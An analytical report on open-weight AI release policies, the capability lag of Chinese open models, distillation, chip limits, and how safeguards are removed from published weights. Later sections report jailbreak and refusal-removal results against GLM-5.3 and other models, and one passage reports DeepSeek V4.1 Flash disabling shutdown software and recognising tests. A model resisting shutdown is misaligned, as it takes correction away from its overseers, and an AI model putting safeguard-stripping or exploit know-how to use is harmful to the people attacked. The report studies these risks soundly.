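Only 3.6% (about 31) of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released in recent years had published safety test results, according to an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, as cited in Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report.

The figure is easy to misread because the nine companies' 857 models, about 95 each, presumably include many small or specialised ones that nobody would expect to be dangerous. Actualno gives no equivalent figure for American companies. Models without published results may also have been tested. In September 2025 a source told the South China Morning Post (*DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says*) that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for frontier risks. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed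 risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* says companies keep information about AI risks confidential because the Chinese authorities are cautious.

An unpublished safety test is worth little to outsiders, who can't check whether it was any good or whether the company acted on it. The documentation DeepSeek released with its V3.2 model in December 2025 didn't mention any safety testing before release. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but argued that developers have to find out whether a model is dangerous before publishing its weights.

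### DeepSeek's levels

A year later, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of a policy for doing this. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. For each, DeepSeek compares a new model's abilities with those of other developers' models and assigns a level. The Chinese technology site IT之家 gives the conditions.

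| Level | The model's ability | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may publish |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | A red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce the risk, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers releasing in stages |
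| L3 | At or above the global frontier | A red-line analysis that shows an adequate safety margin, recorded internally; otherwise no publication |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. If DeepSeek can't show a safety margin, it can delay the model, release a different version or limit the ability in question. According to Inc. Russia, an internal ethics committee gives approval at L2, and a model falls in L3 if it reaches the frontier in any one of the four areas.

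Several parts of DeepSeek's approach are good. Judging each area separately catches a model that is mediocre overall but excellent at writing exploits. Exame (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test models intended for download with its service's protections switched off, which is closer to what a downloader would have. Approval to offer a model through the service doesn't count as approval to publish its weights, so a model could be available only through the service.

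It's also a change of position. AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой* reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July that the company would open even its most powerful models. But Kommersant's *DeepSeek ограничит выпуск ИИ-моделей с открытым кодом* notes that DeepSeek hasn't committed to closing any particular model. DeepSeek decides where the red lines are, judges whether a model is far enough from them, and keeps the record. According to Actualno, DeepSeek says it bases the lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion.

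The deeper problem is that the levels depend on what other developers have released. In July, CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into attacks. GLM-5.2, which CAISI thought was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, scored 21, and Mythos Preview scored 57. If DeepSeek's policy had existed then, and this test had determined the level, a DeepSeek model that scored 30 would have been L2. As soon as another developer published a model that scored 31, DeepSeek's model would have become L1. DeepSeek could then have skipped the red-line analysis, the committee and the tests without guardrails, although its model had not changed. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 in August might well have had this effect.

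There is at least a reason for the line between L1 and L2. Once a stronger open-weight model is available, publishing a weaker one gives criminals little that they don't already have. That reason doesn't apply to the line between L2 and L3, because most of the frontier is closed. A DeepSeek model that scored 60 in July would have been L3, but a new American closed model that scored 70 could have moved it down to L2. The American developer might have vetted every user and filtered every request. Its release would still have relaxed the conditions under which DeepSeek could give a dangerous ability to everyone. (This assumes that DeepSeek counts closed and restricted models as part of the frontier, which is the natural reading of "global".)

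The policy is also a weaker model for other companies than it seems. If every open-weight developer adopted it, only the one in the lead would have to do the demanding checks. The others could stay slightly behind and publish at L1, relying on the leader's judgement. If the leader had no such policy, nobody would do the checks.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank that sees Chinese AI as a national security concern, argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do, not just by how far behind they are. Release policies should use the same standard, because if abilities keep growing, an L1 model in a few years could be more dangerous than any L3 model of 2026.

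### American policies that depend on rivals

Leading American companies have made their safety promises conditional on what competitors do. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

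The last condition is supposed to prevent a race to the bottom, but the minimum it sets falls as the rival's safeguards weaken. If the rival has none, almost any safeguard would satisfy the condition. The requirement to announce the change is more useful, because critics and governments can respond to a public decision.

Anthropic's change went further. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute finds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of the companies cited competitors. The institute's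 reviewers want Anthropic to reverse its change.

A serious argument for conditions like these is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, developers who take fewer precautions will take the lead, and the careful one will lose its influence over what happens next. It is also arguably better for a company to make a conditional promise it will keep than an unconditional one it will break under pressure.

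The conditions in these policies can combine to weaken safeguards at each step, even when every company follows its own policy. If a Chinese developer catches up with Anthropic, Anthropic no longer has a significant lead and doesn't have to pause. If it then releases a stronger model, that raises the frontier and could move a DeepSeek model from L3 to L2. If DeepSeek publishes the weights and OpenAI considers that release high-risk and poorly safeguarded, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. Restraint by one company in this chain doesn't automatically tighten the others' rules.

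### When every release adds only a little

Many of these clauses are based on the idea of marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what is already available. The idea is sensible because a model that explains how to pick a lock adds no risk if a library book explains it just as well. Withholding the model would deprive users of its benefits without protecting anyone. Comparing a new model with existing alternatives also stops critics from blaming AI for dangers that were there before.

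The result depends on what the developer compares the model with, and the policies METR collected differ on this. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons beyond the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for such weapons uses a baseline without generative AI. Neither baseline changes when a rival releases a model. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so it could argue that its model does not if a rival's published model already enables the same attack.

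When developers compare each new model only with what is already available, small increases in risk can add up. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with existing tools, and each new open-weight model adds half a percentage point. Every developer follows a rule that allows it to publish a model if the model adds no more than one point to the attacker's current chance. After 20 releases, that chance is 11%, and no developer has broken the rule. If the rule instead allowed a total increase of three points over the original 1%, it would block the seventh release, and the chance would stop at 4%.

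Each step can be too small to notice. CAISI reports its ExploitBench scores with a standard error of about one point, so a single test would struggle to detect a half-point difference between two models. Twenty developers in a row could each release a model that scores half a point higher than the last and honestly report that it added no measurable risk, even though the score would have risen by ten points in total.

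The baseline also does not come back down, because published models stay in circulation. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point in its case for releasing open-weight models in stages. Defenders can still lower the attacker's chance of success by patching software.

A fixed baseline works only if every developer uses it. If one developer ignores the limit and publishes a model that raises the attacker's chance to 11%, the others don't make the world any safer by stopping at 4%. Marginal-risk reasoning is therefore correct about the twentieth release considered alone, but it underestimates the combined risk of all twenty. Hashim made the same point about DeepSeek's apparent lack of testing, which he said strengthened the American case for cutting corners. One more dangerous model seems to do little harm if such models are going to exist anyway.

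### Are standards rising or falling?

There is good evidence that some lax developers have become more careful. Within a year, DeepSeek went from not mentioning safety tests in its documentation to publishing a release policy. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent, two of China's largest technology companies, have released advanced models that are less capable of cyberattacks. This reduction in capability could survive a model's publication better than a refusal does. In September 2026, a Chinese standards committee issued version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which officially warned for the first time that the most powerful models might bypass their protections and resist being shut down. Actualno considers DeepSeek's policy a direct consequence of that shift in Chinese thinking.

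A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including ones involving blackmail, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). Fangcun AI, a Beijing group that says it received no money or special access from DeepSeek, ran 34 evaluations on the model in October. The model still disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. It often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

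Most of the evidence that safety standards have eroded concerns the leading companies. Four of the highest-rated companies weakened the promise that would have been most burdensome to keep. Between the last two editions of the Future of Life Institute's index, the overall grade fell for four companies (OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek), rose only for Meta, and stayed the same for three. These changes are rough indicators. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C looks worse than it is, because its score is only 0.02 below the boundary.

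Developers' safety standards have become more alike, at least on paper. Developers with almost no published rules have begun to write some, and those with the strictest rules have loosened them. This could improve protections that depend on the least careful developer and make the best developers worse, while leaving the average unchanged.

It is harder to say whether lax rivals caused the loosening. 민 (2026), in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*, reports the Future of Life Institute's concern that weaker pledges by leading companies will press others to lower their standards, in which case the careful developers would be pulling the rest down. Companies can also use rivals as an excuse. A pledge to pause is easy to keep while the danger is distant and much harder once models approach the threshold, so companies might have dropped theirs even without competition from careless developers.

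The conditions themselves are a better clue. Anthropic's depends on whether it has a significant lead, which a competitor can remove whether or not it is careful about safety. Mistral has the lowest safety score of the nine, but its models are well behind the frontier, so it gives Anthropic no reason to hurry. A lax developer seems to pull others down mainly when its models are also strong. GLM-5.3 suggests that more developers could soon be both lax and strong.

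The Future of Life Institute notes that leading companies seemed to contradict themselves when they weakened their own pledges to pause while publicly calling for a pause. The two positions are compatible if the companies would accept a limit that applied to all of them but won't accept the disadvantage of stopping alone.

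## How soon do other developers match a new capability?

If only one company stops development, it keeps its lead only until others catch up. If those companies are less careful, defenders have only that long to fix weaknesses before the capability is available without safeguards. Testers measure this lag by taking a newer model, finding the earliest model that scored at least as well on the same tests, and calculating the time between their release dates.

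In July 2026, AISI measured how many months GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro lagged behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model got five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 came out in June and did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out in February, so it lagged by four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

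AISI also gave both models the same simulated network attack as Mythos Preview. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On average it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model released seven months earlier, which implies a lag of more than seven months. AISI's overall figure of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, the better of the two. In internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

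AISI has less confidence in the seven-month figure, because it comes from only a few simulated networks and because a model might stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. GLM-5.2 had only matched models from before April, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, so the time open-weight models took to match February's best models is a poor guide to how long they would take to match April's.

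The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run at the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower price matters because a model can often do more if it works for longer. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that measured the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. That length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models are also 5.7 months behind, so they can handle tasks about half as long. But when Lyptus gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its task length rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to about ten months of progress. If open models gain as much from a larger budget, a criminal could make up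 the whole lag by spending more. They may gain less, since GLM-5.2 stalled in AISI's test with a budget of 100 million tokens.

### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on hacking, as AISI did, but six months behind overall. It combined many tests using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI chose the values that best fit the results, which came from 35 models and 15 sets of tests for the overall measure. It could then compare models that hadn't all taken the same tests. On its scale, 400 more points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so if one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it 91% of the time.

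By this method, DeepSeek V4-Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI's five-month estimate for the same model covered only short hacking tasks.

Whether a lag shows up can depend on the test. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8, a stronger model overall, both scored 91% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. A test can't separate the leading models when nearly every one of them gets nearly everything right. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and Mythos Preview 80%. Private tests are usually more trustworthy, because the answers to public ones may be in a model's training data.

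The length of the lag also depends on what counts as a match. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If a match means completing the attack at least once, the lag was just over three months. But Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It had also not caught up in its ability to run code of its choice by exploiting the 41 Chrome flaws in ExploitBench, which it never managed and the best models managed for about 20 of the flaws.

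GLM-5.3 was stronger at this when it arrived a month later. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the Anthropic tests in which it nearly matched Mythos Preview used the same Chrome flaws. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues cite, also ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. Z.ai's own results suggest that it caught up more at finding flaws than at exploiting them. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it scored 84.5% at finding flaws, slightly ahead of the 83.8% scored by Anthropic's newer Mythos 5, but only 54.4% at exploiting them, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5.

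Epoch AI estimates a longer lag for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares it with the best closed models on an index of hacking ability. The choice of dates may explain some of the disagreement with Anthropic's result. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), a newsletter dated 23 October, equates the best open-weight model with the top closed models of "6-7 months ago". Six to seven months before that date was late March to late April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the lag is measured to late August instead, when Z.ai published the weights, it would be only four to five months.

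Epoch estimates that the gap in general ability is about four months, and the software organisation Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The gap is larger for models small enough to run on a single server, which are the ones most people could afford to run themselves.

The newest measurement, from 3 December, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an index designed to compare models over several years. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out in December.

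| Measured by | Model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Overall | About 8 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall | 64 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | Overall | 175 days |

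These figures give the lag on a particular date, and the lag grows every day until the next release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1, the model it had matched, had changed. Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use. The lag behind the best model in existence is longer, because developers have their models before they release them and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale.

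Some tests show no lag. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that an Israeli company, A Security, planted flaws in purpose-built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, while GLM-5.3 and the best of five closed models each found 86%. But the closed models included none from Anthropic, and every model worked inside A Security's own attack system, which may have made up for some of the models' weaknesses.

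The shorter estimates deserve more weight in planning than the average does, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for the job.

Closed competitors can catch up even faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made its jump in hacking ability in the same month as Mythos Preview, and by July four publicly released closed models had completed the 32-step attack. Anthropic's lead over other companies that restrict access is therefore often just weeks.

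### How an ability spreads

A release shows other developers that a capability is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning. DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, 130 days later, along with a paper explaining how it had trained it. Competitors need chips and staff to use the published method, but anyone who can run the model can use the weights.

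Staff who move to a competitor bring knowledge that isn't in published papers, including which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and some prominent researchers have moved from America to China. But Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that such examples give a false impression of a general exodus. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less freedom to try new ideas. This is evidence against a large flow of people, but one person with the right knowledge could still save a competitor months of work.

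Training also gets cheaper as chips and algorithms improve. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that this has two effects. More developers can afford to reach a given level of ability (the access effect), but every developer, including the leader, also gets more ability for the same money (the performance effect), so the leaders' advantage need not shrink.

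Suppose the cost of reaching any given ability falls by two-thirds each year. An ability that costs $1 billion today will cost $333 million in a year and $111 million in two, so a developer with $100 million can afford it after about 2.1 years. By then the leader's $1 billion will buy training that would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the leader is still 2.1 years ahead. In general, if the leader spends R times as much and costs fall by a factor of g each year, the lag is ln R/ln g years. A faster fall in costs shortens the lag, but doesn't remove it while the leader keeps outspending its rivals.

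The real lag is much shorter than this simple model predicts. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts America's AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's and Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones. With R at 16 and g at 3, the model predicts a lag of two and a half years. One reason for the difference may be that American computing power is split between several companies and hundreds of millions of users, so the ratio between any two training runs is smaller than 16 to one. Followers also save money by learning from what the leaders have already done.

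Pilz and colleagues conclude from the performance effect that the biggest spenders will usually discover a dangerous ability first, so they can warn others and governments can prepare. But the access effect continues after the warning. In the example above, an ability that first cost a billion dollars costs about $4 million five years later. If that ability is enough to cause a catastrophe, the leader's newer and better model helps only if it can defend against it. The leader may also run out of room to improve. For example, a program that finds nearly every flaw in a piece of software can't stay far ahead of one that finds most of them.

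### What distillation contributes

Distillation is a shortcut in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers (and the reasoning, if visible), and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't have to repeat the expensive work of finding out what a good answer looks like.

Companies openly train smaller models on the output of their own stronger ones. For its R1 paper, DeepSeek trained a smaller model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The smaller model then solved 73% of the problems in an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% when DeepSeek had it learn by trial and error instead.

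The dispute is about distillation, which here means training a model on a competitor's outputs without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. After the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called distillation "stealing", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

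DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of their R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning, but acknowledged that its training data came from the web, which contains plenty of text written by other AI models. Several leading Chinese developers also deny that distillation explains their progress, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

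Even if every allegation is true, nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation contributed. Transformer notes that Kimi K3's abilities could owe more to copying or more to its developers' ingenuity. The number of exchanges isn't enough to work out distillation's contribution. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, far fewer than the examples in DeepSeek's own experiment, but a small number of well-chosen answers could still teach a model a lot.

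GLM-5.3 illustrates the uncertainty. Z.ai's description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text. Its scores for exploiting software flaws more than doubled in two months with no new base model. Distilled answers are useful at this stage, but so is practice on tasks that a computer can mark automatically, such as whether an attack worked. Z.ai also presumably couldn't get answers from Mythos Preview itself, given Anthropic's restriction.

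A developer can't use distillation to copy an ability until another developer has it, so distillation can greatly shorten a follower's lag without putting the follower ahead. The follower doesn't have to copy the safeguards along with the ability, because it chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals.

Developers of closed models have started making them harder to copy. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026, and developers hide their models' full reasoning, which is the most useful part to copy. Tom's Hardware reports that this is causing problems for DeepSeek.

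### Chips as a brake

The shortage of advanced chips is probably the biggest obstacle for Chinese developers. In comments to investors that leaked in July, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could offer him 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer reports that Huawei expected to make about 750,000 chips in 2026 for all its customers, so DeepSeek alone would have needed more than a quarter of them. These production figures support Liang's account, though a founder talking to investors has some reason to blame his suppliers.

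Huawei's chips are also weaker. Tom's Hardware lists the forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 petaflops (2 quadrillion calculations per second) in a low-precision format common in AI, compared with 50 for Nvidia's Rubin when running a trained model. China's abundant electricity makes inefficient chips cheaper to run, but Qian points out that it can't replace the missing chips and memory.

Chinese developers have partly worked around the shortage by using American chips. Kratsios claims that Moonshot trained Kimi on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which were either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. The US government has since tightened its rules on renting, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less computing power.

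According to Tom's Hardware, the lag could grow to nine months if the defences against distillation also hold. That is plausible, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November, was only 64 days behind. Moonshot may have done most of the training before the new restrictions took effect, in which case the next few releases will be a better test. If the lag does grow, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was a lack of chips or a lack of other models' answers to train on, because restrictions on both tightened at about the same time.

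Chips may also matter more as developers devote more of their computing to post-training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training used about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026. Z.ai's rapid improvement of GLM-5.2 shows how much a developer can gain from post-training without training a new base model. If further gains need ever more computing, they will become harder for companies short of chips. The shortage is much less of an obstacle to someone who downloads a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

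## What becomes of safeguards when model weights are published?

Safeguards that run on the developer's servers do not apply to a downloaded copy of the model. A developer can publish a filter along with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can easily switch the filter off. In 2026 Anthropic banned accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could do this partly because Claude runs on a closed system that the company oversees, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

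The developer can also no longer correct its mistakes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

The security company Mindgard got past the refusals of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot. The model then produced dangerous information about weapons and set up an assistant for itself with even fewer restrictions. Mindgard told CBS News that it had alerted Moonshot and received no reply. Even if Moonshot fixes the flaw in its next model, every existing copy of Kimi 2.6 will still have it.

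Safeguards in the weights, such as refusal training, come with the download. But Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the most a developer can hope for is to make removal too much trouble. How well a safeguard survives publication therefore depends mostly on how hard it is to remove.

### Ten minutes of work

Safeguards on most open-weight models offer very little protection once the weights are published. In May 2026 the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of models from Meta and Google. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Financial Times report as carried by the Irish Times, says the Financial Times removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the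 original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote code for stealing credit card details.

Most users of altered models don't have to do even this much, because they can download a copy someone else has altered. The creator of the software used in the test told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had 13 million downloads in total. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These are his own figures, but CBS News found more than 8,000 models under the usual label for such copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, so his count of models is at least plausible. Neither the number of models nor the number of downloads measures how many people use altered models, since a popular model may appear in many versions and one person can download several.

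Many of these users may have harmless reasons, such as security training or annoyance at a model that refuses reasonable requests. But Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Google told the Financial Times that the removal of safeguards is a known problem for all open models and that it tests its own rigorously before release. A person close to Meta said that the company doesn't publish models that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk. Neither answer depends on published models continuing to refuse harmful requests. If a model isn't capable enough to do serious damage, removing its safeguards matters much less. GLM-5.3 is the most important case so far where that reassurance did not apply.

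### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported that Z.ai limited the most sensitive functions to selected partners and verified users during the delay between announcing the model on 14 August and publishing its weights. Z.ai published the weights on 25 August, three days earlier than promised, so outside partners had the model for 11 days before everyone else.

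*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once they had the weights.

The GLM-5.3 licence does little to keep safeguards in place. *GLM-5.3*, an Italian technology company's review of the release, describes the licence as almost identical to the MIT licence, a short and very permissive one common in open-source software. Users may run the model, fine-tune it, sell it and distribute altered versions. The one added condition is that businesses must pass a security review by Z.ai before using the model commercially if they offer other people direct access to it and, with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion in any twelve months. This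 covers a few giant cloud companies, which are the hosts most likely to have their own monitoring. GLM-5.3-Flash, a version less than half the size, has the plain MIT licence. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash about 441,000 times and the full model about 94,000 times.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September. In the test of known Chrome flaws, the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, only six fewer than Mythos Preview. In a second, internal test, it took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. That difference of about two tasks could easily be chance. Two other leading open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored zero.

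Anthropic's researchers also used the models to attack real software in sealed-off environments. Kumari reports that one researcher spent less than an hour supervising GLM-5.3 over a day. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. In another experiment, the smaller Flash model combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of a researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Anthropic reported the new flaws to the browser's maintainers.

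Other tests may overstate this ability. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the security firm Irregular examined GLM-5.3's successes at finding flaws in open-source code, and that in about 80% of them the model had relied partly on code memorised from training. It may have recognised some flaws instead of discovering them. But memory can't explain an attack built on browser flaws that nobody had reported. Attackers can also do plenty of damage with flaws that are already public if their target hasn't installed the latest patches.

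GLM-5.3 refused when Anthropic's testers made a malicious request directly. Two simple workarounds that left the weights unchanged succeeded 64% and 92% of the time, and a copy from which the researchers had removed the refusals complied every time. On two of three sets of harmful requests, the removal cut the model's refusal rate from more than 90% to about 3% and 2%, while its general scientific ability stayed broadly the same. Tom's Hardware reports a refusal rate of 6% after removal, and 14% for Flash, so the exact figure depends on the model and the test.

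Removing the safeguards took 2,200 hours of computing on AI chips, which Anthropic priced at about $4,400. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* adds that the researchers had no previous experience with the method. Press accounts differ on whether the $4,400 was for the full model or for Flash, but the difference is less important because only one person has to pay. Several outside developers published altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its release, and after that everyone else only had to download one.

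### How far to trust the comparison

Tom's Hardware notes that when Anthropic published these results, it was competing with Z.ai, preparing to sell shares to the public and campaigning for regulation. But Anthropic's findings on the model's abilities broadly match those of the US government's testers.

Claude resisted the same attacks, but the comparison is only partly fair to Z.ai. Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards", unlike other frontier models. According to Tom's Hardware, however, GLM-5.3 as released refuses harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models do. The most successful attack relied on altering the model's weights, which outsiders can't do to Claude, and it would probably have worked on an open-weight model from a much more careful company. The 64% and 92% results are a fairer criticism of Z.ai, because better refusal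 training might have lowered them.

Tom's Hardware also objects that running the model is too expensive for an ordinary criminal. It estimates that the full GLM-5.3 needs eight high-end Nvidia chips, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy or about $30 an hour to rent, and that producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That would deter a casual attacker, but a criminal gang that expects a large ransom can afford it. Flash built its attack in eight hours, which would cost about $240 on the same rented chips.

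### Protection that lasts longer

Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model against simulated attempts to fine-tune its safeguards away. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to an attack could defeat protections that had looked durable in the original tests.

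Attempts to delete knowledge after training have done no better. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che and colleagues found that they could undo leading methods of this kind within 16 steps of fine-tuning. Both approaches are difficult because the defender must finalize the protection before publishing, whereas attackers can study the finished model for as long as they like and only have to succeed once.

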